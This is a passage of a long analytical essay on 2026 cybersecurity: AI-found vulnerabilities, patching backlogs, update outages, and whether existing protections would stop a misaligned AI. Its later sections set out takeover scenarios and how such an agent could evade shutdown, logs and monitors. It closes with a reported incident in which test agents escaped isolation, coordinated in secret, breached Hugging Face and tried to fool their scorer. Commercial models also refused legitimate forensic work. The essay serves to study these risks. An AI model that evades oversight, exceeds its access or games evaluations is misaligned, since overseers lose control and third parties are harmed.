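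Other readers thought Odlyzko drew too much comfort from the past. If a few extreme events account for most of the harm, many quiet years are weak evidence about the next one. One reader called the essay an example of the "normalization of deviance", a term for how NASA's managers came to treat warning signs as normal before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. *Unsafe at Any Clock Speed* (Peisert, 2022) begins with the physicist Richard Feynman's comment after that accident that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

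The comparison is a bit unfair to defenders, who can learn from a near miss and fix what caused it. But someone has to notice the near miss first, and nobody knows how many backdoors like the one in XZ Utils are still in place.

Apart from luck, each of these protections assumes something about the attacker:

| Protection | Evidence for it | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions check and reverse transactions | Good: stolen card numbers are cheap, and banks stopped most of the Bangladesh theft | Wants something that has to pass through an institution |
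| Attackers make mistakes and need accomplices | Good for ordinary crime, less certain for the most skilled attackers | Is human, and can't do all the work alone |
| Intrusions leave traces | Mixed: experts traced Stuxnet, but Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for years | Fears punishment, or needs more time than investigators do |
| Disorderly systems confuse intruders | Weak: better for variety than for tangled code | Finds unfamiliar systems slow and costly to learn |
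| Slow, physical steps | Fairly good: paper voting records, and switches that engineers can work by hand | Can't easily act in the physical world or recruit people who can |
| Backups | Good when attackers can't reach them | Can't destroy or alter every copy |
| Mass attacks must pay on average | Good: most careless users come to no harm | Wants money, and pays for the work on each target |
| Criminals and spies need working networks | Good: ransomware gangs help victims who pay, and spies stay quiet | Gains more from a working system than from a ruined one |
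| Fear of retaliation | Plausible but hard to prove: Volt Typhoon's unused access fits it | Has something to lose, and expects the victim to identify it |
| Luck | Clear in the case of XZ Utils | Nothing, but nobody can rely on it |

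## Can patching keep pace now that AI finds the flaws?

Many of these protections work by giving defenders time. Until recently, finding a serious flaw in well-tested software and writing an exploit for it took skilled people weeks or months, so few attackers could do it often. In 2026 AI models began to do both in hours. Defenders can use the same models, so the year has tested whether they can repair software as fast as AI finds its flaws.

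### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it decided not to release to the public because the model was skilled at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

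*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic searches for flaws. Engineers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and ask the model to find a vulnerability, using a prompt of about a paragraph. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and writes a report with a demonstration. Many copies work at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model considers most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then reads the reports and discards the trivial ones.

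One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, even though the operating system's developers had spent decades removing old flaws. It let an attacker crash any machine that accepted a connection. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other problems. Mythos Preview was also much better at writing exploits than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic had both models try to exploit flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

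In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier says that Mythos Preview is not better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. If he is right, the situation is more urgent, because attackers can already use the other models.

### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic reported in a May update that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. In the nine years that Shi and colleagues studied, people had found about 180 a year.

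Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, many of which depend on volunteers. Its figures for flaws of high or critical severity, as of 22 May, show where the work piled up:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reported a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| They confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| They also agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
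| Anthropic told the developers | 530 |
| The developers released a patch | 75 |

The last figure was low partly because the developers had only a few weeks. But some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, examined Anthropic's public record of the open-source work in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings by early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

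Not all of these findings deserve a patch. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about it did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, by contrast, contractors hired by Anthropic had given exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. The maintainers know better how people use their software, so their lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

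VulnCheck's criticism is still somewhat unfair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Those flaws probably make up most of the project's findings, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. The record also seems incomplete even for open-source software. Garrity noticed in September that it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard.

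Companies can patch their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. So the main shortage is of people who know a program well enough to change it safely, and volunteer projects have the fewest of them.

AI also changes Rescorla's old calculation about whether to report a flaw. His doubts about reporting depended on a low value of *p*, the chance that an attacker would later find the same flaw. If many people search the same code with similar models, *p* rises, and keeping quiet becomes more dangerous. In an early sign of this, Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's record that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. A higher *p* also makes it riskier to give developers the customary 90 days before publishing a flaw.

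### The flood in numbers

Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly release, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the October release fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

Press reports compare the year's CVE total with earlier years in several conflicting ways. VulnCheck counted the 100,000th CVE of 2026 on 13 November, but another tracker had only 97,664 the next morning, as KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) notes. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the catalogue's own records, which contain 47,801 entries for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to early December. The growth came mostly in the second half of the year:

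| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 11,913 | 14,615 | 1.2 |
| April to June | 11,677 | 20,288 | 1.7 |
| July to September | 11,535 | 36,930 | 3.2 |
| October and November | 7,244 | 34,224 | 4.7 |

Entries rated high or critical rose a little faster than the total, roughly tripling from 17,378 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 53,500 in the same months of 2026.

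These counts don't show how many flaws AI found, because a CVE record doesn't have to include how the flaw was found. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) traced nearly all the unexpected growth up to April to two organisations that had begun to report far more. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some organisations were clearing backlogs. Some entries may not be vulnerabilities. Jericho's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) explains that the Linux kernel team gives CVE numbers to ordinary bugs because it reasons that any bug could be a security bug.

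VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, about 3% of the entries. Yet Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that AI accounts for most of the growth. He can be right despite the low count, since many people who find a flaw with AI don't mention it. The timing also supports his view. In May, Gamblin raised the forecast for the whole year from 43,757 to 65,632, and the actual total passed the higher figure in September. Clearing backlogs seems unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

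### PHP, Java and cryptography

The repair that alarmed most people was to PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. AI had helped researchers find two critical flaws that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade and could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. McHugh and Burrows (2026), in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability*, report that OpenAI led two months of private work with researchers and security companies before the PHP Foundation released fixes on 21 October.

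The FBI advised anyone who could not update a site immediately to take it offline, and several governments did so. Britain said that some limited services might be unavailable, and Finland's government site came back with some content missing. Japan took down parts of some government sites, although its government had received no reports of damage from attacks through the flaws. People had also disconnected systems in 1988 and 2003, but this time they did so before an attack instead of during one.

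TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that Calif, a security startup, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to find a series of flaws in Java. Calif told Oracle, which maintains Java, in October. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and agencies of five governments then helped coordinate the fixes. Oracle's patch was ready when the US cybersecurity agency CISA told companies to update in November. The response was better coordinated than the one to Heartbleed, but companies will probably be slow to install the patch. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, and years after the Log4j flaw was disclosed, many Java programs still contained old copies of that library.

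A third kind of problem appeared on 5 December. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unreleased models discovered them during testing. The companies told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

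Engineers can't patch a flaw in a cipher's mathematics. They have to replace the cipher, and both ends of every connection must support the new one, which can take a long time. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, an algorithm then used in website certificates, was weaker than intended, but the major browsers didn't stop accepting certificates that used it until around 2017. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. If the weakness is in encryption, switching can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded.

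### The race after a patch

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a patched program to find the flaw, then work out how to attack machines that still run the old version. This used to take experts weeks. WannaCry, for example, appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast Anthropic's models could turn a security patch into a working exploit for the flaw it fixes. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. The model produced its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The median patch in the test had been visible in Firefox's public source code for 19 days before users received it.

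The researchers then tried 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. The model again produced eight complete exploits, for about $2,000 each, before a typical company's machines would have received the patches. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of machines, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

These tests leave out part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running alone, without the browser's other defences, and the Windows exploits work only if the attacker already has a limited account on the machine. But the skilled people attackers used to lack most were those who could read patches, and anyone with access to such a model can now skip most of that work.

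A simple model shows what the extra speed is worth to an attacker. Suppose that owners install a patch at a steady rate, so that the number of unpatched machines halves every *h* days. The share still unpatched after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

These figures are illustrative, not measurements:

| Unpatched machines halve every | Exploit arrives on day 30 | On day 7 | On day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% unpatched | 85% | 98% |
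| 7 days | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 day | almost none | 1% | 50% |

In the first row, an exploit that arrives on day 1 instead of day 30 can reach about twice as many vulnerable machines. That is bad, but about half of those machines would still have been vulnerable a month later. The second row is more worrying. An organisation that patches within about a week used to be fairly safe from an exploit that took a month to arrive, but it has almost no advantage over a slower organisation when the exploit arrives in a day.

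Real patching is less regular than the model assumes. After Heartbleed, the owners of important sites acted within two days, while other machines stayed vulnerable for years. The model therefore probably exaggerates the danger to large websites and understates how long the worst-maintained machines remain exposed.

Published figures for how fast attackers exploit new flaws vary widely. Recorded Future, a security company, told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time fell from 72 hours to 24 hours within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports VulnCheck's median of 80 days and a claim by the journalist Nicole Perlroth that the mean is minus seven days. A mean can be negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a fix exists. The median is probably so long because it includes old flaws that attackers exploit for the first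 time. Healey cites a fall from ten months to three hours over five years. These figures can't all measure the same thing, but both of those that include an earlier value show attackers getting faster.

Defenders have been getting slower. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) and Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* report Verizon's measurements of how organisations handle flaws that attackers are known to use:

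| Measure | Previous figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days | 80 days |
| Median time to patch (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of known exploited flaws fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |

Most of Verizon's data come from 2025, so organisations were already falling behind on patching before Mythos Preview and the largest rise in reported flaws.

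### When the patch is the problem

The obvious response is to install patches sooner, but every patch can break something. Suppose that each one has a probability *q* of causing a fault, independently of the others. The chance that *n* patches cause at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each patch has a 0.1% chance (*q*) of containing a fault, then 170 patches, about as many as Microsoft released in October 2025, give a 16% chance of at least one fault. July's 622 patches give 46%, and October's 1,400 give 75%. If rushed testing doubles *q*, the chance with 1,400 patches rises to 94%.

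The value of *q* is invented, and the model leaves out a lot. No organisation uses every Microsoft product, Microsoft combines many fixes into one update, and most faults are minor. Even so, an organisation that has to install eight times as many patches needs each one to be eight times as reliable to have the same number of faults.

A run of outages between 12 and 17 November made this look less theoretical, though officials and the organisations involved found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused any of them. Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly 24 hours. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled over 9,100 flights that Friday. The National Security Agency's classified network and Apple's iCloud also went down, and customers of the bank Chase couldn't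 access their money.

Lichtenberg collected most of the official explanations:

| Organisation | Official explanation | Officially linked to patching? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A bug introduced by a July update to network servers | Linked to an update, not specifically to a security fix |
| FAA | A contractor replacing copper wiring with fibre | No |
| Chase | A "technical issue" | No |
| NSA | "Temporary degradation" during routine maintenance | Yes, by the director of national intelligence |
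| Apple | A faulty internal update | Linked to an update, not specifically to a security fix |

The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported that the director of national intelligence had attributed the outage to security patches. The NSA's own statement didn't mention patches.

According to Stanciuc, three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately made a broader claim to members of Congress, blaming the outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws. That is plausible for the banks, which had a lot to patch. But it doesn't fit the FAA's explanation, and Microsoft's bug was four months old. The evidence links one outage to the surge in patches fairly well, but doesn't establish whether the surge caused the others.

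An earlier case had already shown how much damage a bad update can do. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose software watches for intruders, sent customers a small file describing new signs of attack. The file made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, so it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. About 8.5 million computers went down, more than 100 times as many as the Slammer worm infected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand.

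Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a firm that models the cost of outages for insurers, estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion, more than the usual estimate for WannaCry. Most of the affected machines were working again within about a week.

CrowdStrike's file reached customers the way fast patches must, automatically and nearly everywhere at once, though it was not itself a patch for a vulnerability. The company has since released such files in stages, so a fault shows up on a few machines first. This is a good compromise for faults that appear immediately, and a delay of a few hours reduces security only slightly. Staging would not have helped much with Microsoft's July bug, which caused no major outage until November, when Microsoft was rerouting traffic.

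### Did attacks rise as well?

Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, but the rise was smaller than the rise in discoveries. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two thirds more than in 2025.

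VulnCheck found a smaller increase, counting 495 flaws whose first known attack came in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 884 for all of 2025, so the rate rose by about 12%. New CVE entries in the first half rose by 48%, and the share of new flaws that attackers used fell from 1.9% to 1.4%.

AI-found flaws were not unusually attractive to attackers. In the first half of the year, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck identified, or 1.3%. By November they had exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. One recent attack used a flaw that Anthropic's scanner had found in Drupal, a program for building websites. *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the patch.

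Attackers also don't seem to be using AI mainly to find secret flaws. In 2025, 29% of newly exploited flaws were already under attack by the day their CVE entry appeared. ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026* (2026) puts the share at 23% for the first half of 2026. Google's researchers attribute the rise in attacks to faster use of published flaws, and suspect hackers are using AI to read patches. That makes patch lag more important than the number of zero-days.

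Some of the increase predates the new models. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of new, serious flaws under confirmed attack had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146.

These figures are only partly reassuring. Google's count stops in August and VulnCheck's in June, but almost a third of the year's CVE entries appeared in October and November. If the median delay is still about 80 days, attackers will first use many of those flaws in 2027. The counts also weight each flaw equally, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand.

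### Safer software, or the return of the worms

Schneier made the case for the defenders in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay written before the announcement of Mythos Preview. A defender who finds a flaw can fix it once and deny it to every attacker. Developers will be able to search new code for flaws before they release it, leaving attackers only subtle ones, if any. People may also have AI write small programs for their own use, which outsiders will rarely get to examine.

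But Schneier expects old software to remain exposed, especially in cameras, cars, factories and power grids, where often nobody can supply a patch. He is also less confident that AI can fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair needs wider testing and a better understanding of the system. A reader added that in fields with strict safety rules, even a finished patch must go through a long approval process, and that changing those rules will take years.

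Six months earlier, Schneier had been more pessimistic. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, he and two co-authors warned that AI might shift the advantage completely to attackers, because defenders could no longer count on having time to patch.

Healey expects a return to the years of Slammer and Code Red, because he thinks AI will find flaws faster than people can patch them. He borrows a former White House official's image of a "great cleansing forest fire" that destroys old software and lets safer software replace it. In the meantime, AI would protect mainly rich organisations and the customers of a few large AI companies. Even that protection could be unreliable, because the US government briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

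Schneier and Healey disagree less than they seem to. Both think, as do Carlini and colleagues, that software could end up much safer, and both worry about equipment that nobody maintains. They differ mainly over how bad the years before then will be.

The formula for the stock of flaws, *b* × *L*, helps separate the two parts of their forecasts. If a project adds 100 flaws a year and AI helps its developers fix each one within three months instead of four years, the stock falls from about 400 to 25. Even if careless use of AI to write code doubles the number of new flaws, the stock is only 50. But *L* doesn't change for a camera whose maker has gone out of business, and attackers can now find its flaws much more easily.

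Some evidence suggests that the flood is levelling off. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in early November that it had peaked. The CVE totals grew by 26% in August, 22% in September, 14% in October and only 1% in November. But the first days of December brought more entries per day than November. Even a plateau wouldn't prove that flaws are running out, because the people who check and publish them may have reached their limit.

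Someone would also have to write Healey's worms. Slammer earned its author nothing, so a ransomware gang would gain little from another worm like it. But many early worm writers were amateurs who wanted attention. A working Windows exploit costs about $2,000, so people like them could afford to try again.

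## Would the same protections hold against a capable misaligned AI?

The amateurs who might write Healey's new worms would be human, so they would make mistakes, run out of time and fear prison. Most of the protections that have prevented a digital catastrophe depend on attackers having these limits. Critics of the optimistic argument expect a different kind of attacker, which for a long time they could describe only in stories and thought experiments. But in July 2026, several hundred AI agents attacked a company without any person telling them to.

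### The critics' case

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a defence must hold in every odd case an adversary can find, and they don't expect any defence to hold against a superintelligent AI. Kraus sets out their reasons. The switches in a computer chip work far faster than the neurons in a brain, so an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could copy itself in minutes. It might also use science that nobody has discovered yet, which defenders couldn't prepare for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting such an AI to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern army.

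Three chapters of their book describe Sable, an AI that gets around its safety checks, steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, and then starts a pandemic. In the retelling by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Sable does this so that people desperate for a cure will give it more computing power and access to physical resources. Sable does need accomplices, then, but it gets them by making itself useful.

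Kraus objects that everyone else in the story is implausibly passive. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and spy agencies that detect its attacks always blame human hackers. People could also strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past. For instance, an AI company could guard its models more closely, and cheap language models could check a stronger model's messages for signs of malice. These are good objections to the story, but they are weaker against the general argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which route an AI would take.

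*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on a sudden breakout. It assumes that defences work well at first, and illustrates this with the novel *Accelerando*, in which a worldwide immune system built out of the World Health Organization contains a million outbreaks of runaway machines. That system is roughly the patched internet on a planetary scale.

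The author expects ordinary people to lose out anyway, because digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least a few will probably try to gather as many resources as they can. Those few will leave the most descendants. Once the solar system has no unclaimed resources left, humans will be slow and weak owners of things that stronger beings want. The author experienced something similar in the video game *Factorio*, where a player builds factories on an inhabited planet. Even while trying hard not to harm the natives, the author kept noticing how convenient it would be if the natives' colony weren't on top of the oil.

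Security patches would not prevent this, because it could happen without a break-in. But the argument has many steps, and its author is very uncertain about them. The author also accepts that powerful AIs that cared about the outcome could agree to prevent it, if they did so early enough. The internet's history offers little evidence about whether they would.

### Protections a misaligned agent would mostly escape

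A useful test case for these protections is an AI agent that is as good as the best human hackers, can run as thousands of copies, and has a goal its developers would stop it from pursuing if they knew about it. An AI with unlimited abilities would be a poor test because it would get past any protection by definition.

**The profit motive** protects most people today because attacking them costs more (*C* in Herley's formula) than the attacker can expect to gain (*p* × *G*). For the agent, *C* is the price of computing time, which somebody else may be paying, and *G* is whatever brings its goal closer, which needn't be money. Suppose it needs one engineer's password at a power company and expects to get it after 10,000 attempts at $2 each. A thief who could sell the password for $500 wouldn't spend $20,000 to get it, but the agent might.

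A misaligned AI would still face some financial limits. To rent computers or pay people, it would have to earn or steal money like anyone else.

**Fear of retaliation** restrains states, and fear of prison restrains some criminals. Governments can't imprison an AI agent or threaten its cities, but they can shut it down. An agent that must keep running to reach its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, but it can do that by hiding as well as by behaving. If it has thousands of copies, it can also risk losing a few. So the threat of shutdown might make the agent attack more carefully rather than deter it, much as Volt Typhoon stayed quiet while keeping its access.

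### Protections it would weaken

**The need for accomplices** makes a human plot riskier with every person who joins. If each of *n* members has an independent chance *r* of reporting it, the chance that the plot stays secret is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each of a group's 700 members independently has a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that they all keep quiet is less than one in a thousand. But an AI agent can use copies of itself for any work done on a computer, and copies don't decide independently. If one copy would keep quiet, most of the others probably would too, so needing many participants would no longer protect anyone.

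The agent would still need people for physical work, at least until robots are much better. It could hire them without telling them who they were working for, as gangs do with money mules, but any of them might notice something odd. AIs that were not its copies might also expose it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect different AIs to collude against humans. Kraus replies that developers might not need perfect alignment to prevent widespread collusion. That seems right, since a few honest AIs in the right places could raise the alarm, though this would help only if people believed them.

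A capable misaligned AI would still make mistakes, though they might not be the ones a person would make. It can practise an attack many times on its own copy of a program, but it can't practise on things it has no copy of, such as an engineer's reaction to an unfamiliar warning. Its mistakes help only if a defender notices them in time.

**Traces** are harder to assess. An agent may work faster than investigators can read its logs, though they can use AI to read them too. It may also be able to alter the logs. Developers have another source of evidence, because many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. This text is very useful as long as it contains the model's actual reasoning in a language people can read. In the book, one of the warning signs that Sable's makers ignore is that it has begun to think in a language they can't yet interpret.

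### Protections that would still bind it

**Institutions** would still check and reverse transactions. A bank can refuse an AI agent's transfer as easily as a thief's, and a land registry can cancel a fraudulent sale whoever arranged it. But no institution can reverse the theft of information, and the stolen information could include a copy of the AI itself. Once a copy is running on a computer abroad, the AI's developers can only try to find the computer's owner and ask them to turn it off.

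**Backups** may be the strongest protection, because an AI agent can't alter a disc locked in a cupboard. They would let people recover data that an AI destroyed, as they do after ransomware attacks, but they would help much less against an AI that tried to take control without damaging data. Restoring a machine also restores the flaws that let the intruder in, and restoring a misaligned model from a backup produces the same misaligned model.

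Power and chips matter even more to an AI than working banks do to a ransomware gang. A large model runs on specialised chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and people to replace failed parts. An agent that crippled the power grid would probably shut itself down, so it has a strong reason not to cause a digital catastrophe. Critics usually answer that the agent would wait until it no longer depended on people. The wait could be long, which would give people more chances to notice.

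**The physical world** would also slow an agent down. Access to a control room's computers doesn't necessarily let an intruder keep the power off, as Russia found in Ukraine. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could use simulations and careful reasoning to make up for a lack of experiments. Kraus agrees that this might speed up research a lot, but doubts that it would make inventions such as self-copying microscopic factories easy. Barak points out that nuclear and chemical attacks require materials and manufacturing that are hard to hide. He worries more about biological weapons, because many more people could get the materials and the main thing they lack is knowledge.

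A capable misaligned AI would escape the protections that discourage attackers, but it would still face most of those that limit what an attacker can do. That is better than the critics' stories suggest, but much worse than today, when both kinds of protection work together.

### AI on the side of the defenders

So far the agent has faced human defenders. Barak thinks this is the wrong comparison, and argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that humanity can survive a superintelligence with bad goals. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If the country were sent 200 years into the past, it might rule the world. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. On this view, humanity's survival depends on how powerful a hostile AI is compared with everyone else.

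Barak measures this roughly in computing power, which people can use for attack, for defence or for ordinary business. A simple version of the idea is that defenders hold out if

*D* > *m* × *A*

- *D* is the computing power that defenders use.
- *A* is the computing power that attackers use.
- *m* is the number of units of defence needed to cancel one unit of attack.

If defenders have 30% of the world's AI computing power and hostile AIs have 1%, the defenders are safe from any kind of attack for which *m* is below 30. Barak adds that very large attacks are disproportionately hard. For example, killing a thousand people at once takes more effort than killing the same number in many small attacks.

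A commenter on the post replied that *m* has to be high for only one technology. With superintelligent AI, the commenter expects about a hundred years of technological progress in five, including several new ways to kill a great many people. Defenders would have to deal with all of them in a short time. If ten such technologies appear and defenders have a 95% chance of coping with each, their chance of coping with all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This assumes that the outcomes are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, but coping with all ten would still be harder than coping with one. The commenter also notes that people in 1825 couldn't have stopped an asteroid, even though stopping one is possible in principle.

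Barak answered that he wasn't promising safety. His claim applies only if good AIs dominate bad ones as completely as the United States dominates North Korea. He said a balance like the one between the United States and Russia wouldn't be enough.

That is a demanding condition, and it depends on most of the powerful AIs being trustworthy. Another commenter doubted that they would be, because AIs are far more alike than people are, so if developers fail to align one, they will probably fail with the others for the same reason. A third partly disagreed, since different companies train their models differently. The concern about similarity is still serious. Internet worms spread so well for a similar reason, because nearly every computer ran the same Microsoft software.

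In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather limit an AI's power than rely on a contest between superintelligences. They distinguish power, the ability to change the world around it, from capability. They expect companies to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. Companies can also keep control by familiar methods, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs.

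Since nobody knows how AI will develop, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. For example, they would rely more on filtering AI-written scam emails at the receiving end than on models refusing to write them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies because this creates single points of failure.

Resilience is worth building whichever side is right about AI. Offline backups and manual switches help against storms and criminals, and they are among the few things that would still hinder a misaligned agent. The argument is weaker where it assumes that people decide how much power an AI gets, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them.

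### The breach of Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, had 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one particular flaw to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a solution, and some of those may not have one.

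The agents were supposed to work alone, without the internet. They found ways around both restrictions, and some went on to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives most of these dates, and three outside investigators supplied some of the others:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
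| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI repairs it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
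| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the main model involved |

The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private collections of code and a limited amount of other internal data, some of which they posted publicly. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and data, and said its published software was clean. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. The agents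 did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of a language model that sorts its security warnings. The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It tried leading commercial models, but they refused because the material looked like hacking. So it used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. The company rebuilt the affected machines, changed its credentials and reported the attack to the police. After the attack, which had taken place over a weekend, it also changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

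OpenAI was slower. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own role only after agents had gained control of part of its research network and set off an alarm there, almost eight weeks after one of its teams saw the first signs. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found out and the public a day later. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the security news site The Record predicted questions about liability and disclosure.

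### What the investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at the company examining what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, describes a much larger incident than early reports of an agent looking for test answers had suggested.

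One agent set up a message board on 8 July, and about 1,200 agents found it. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got the answer. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

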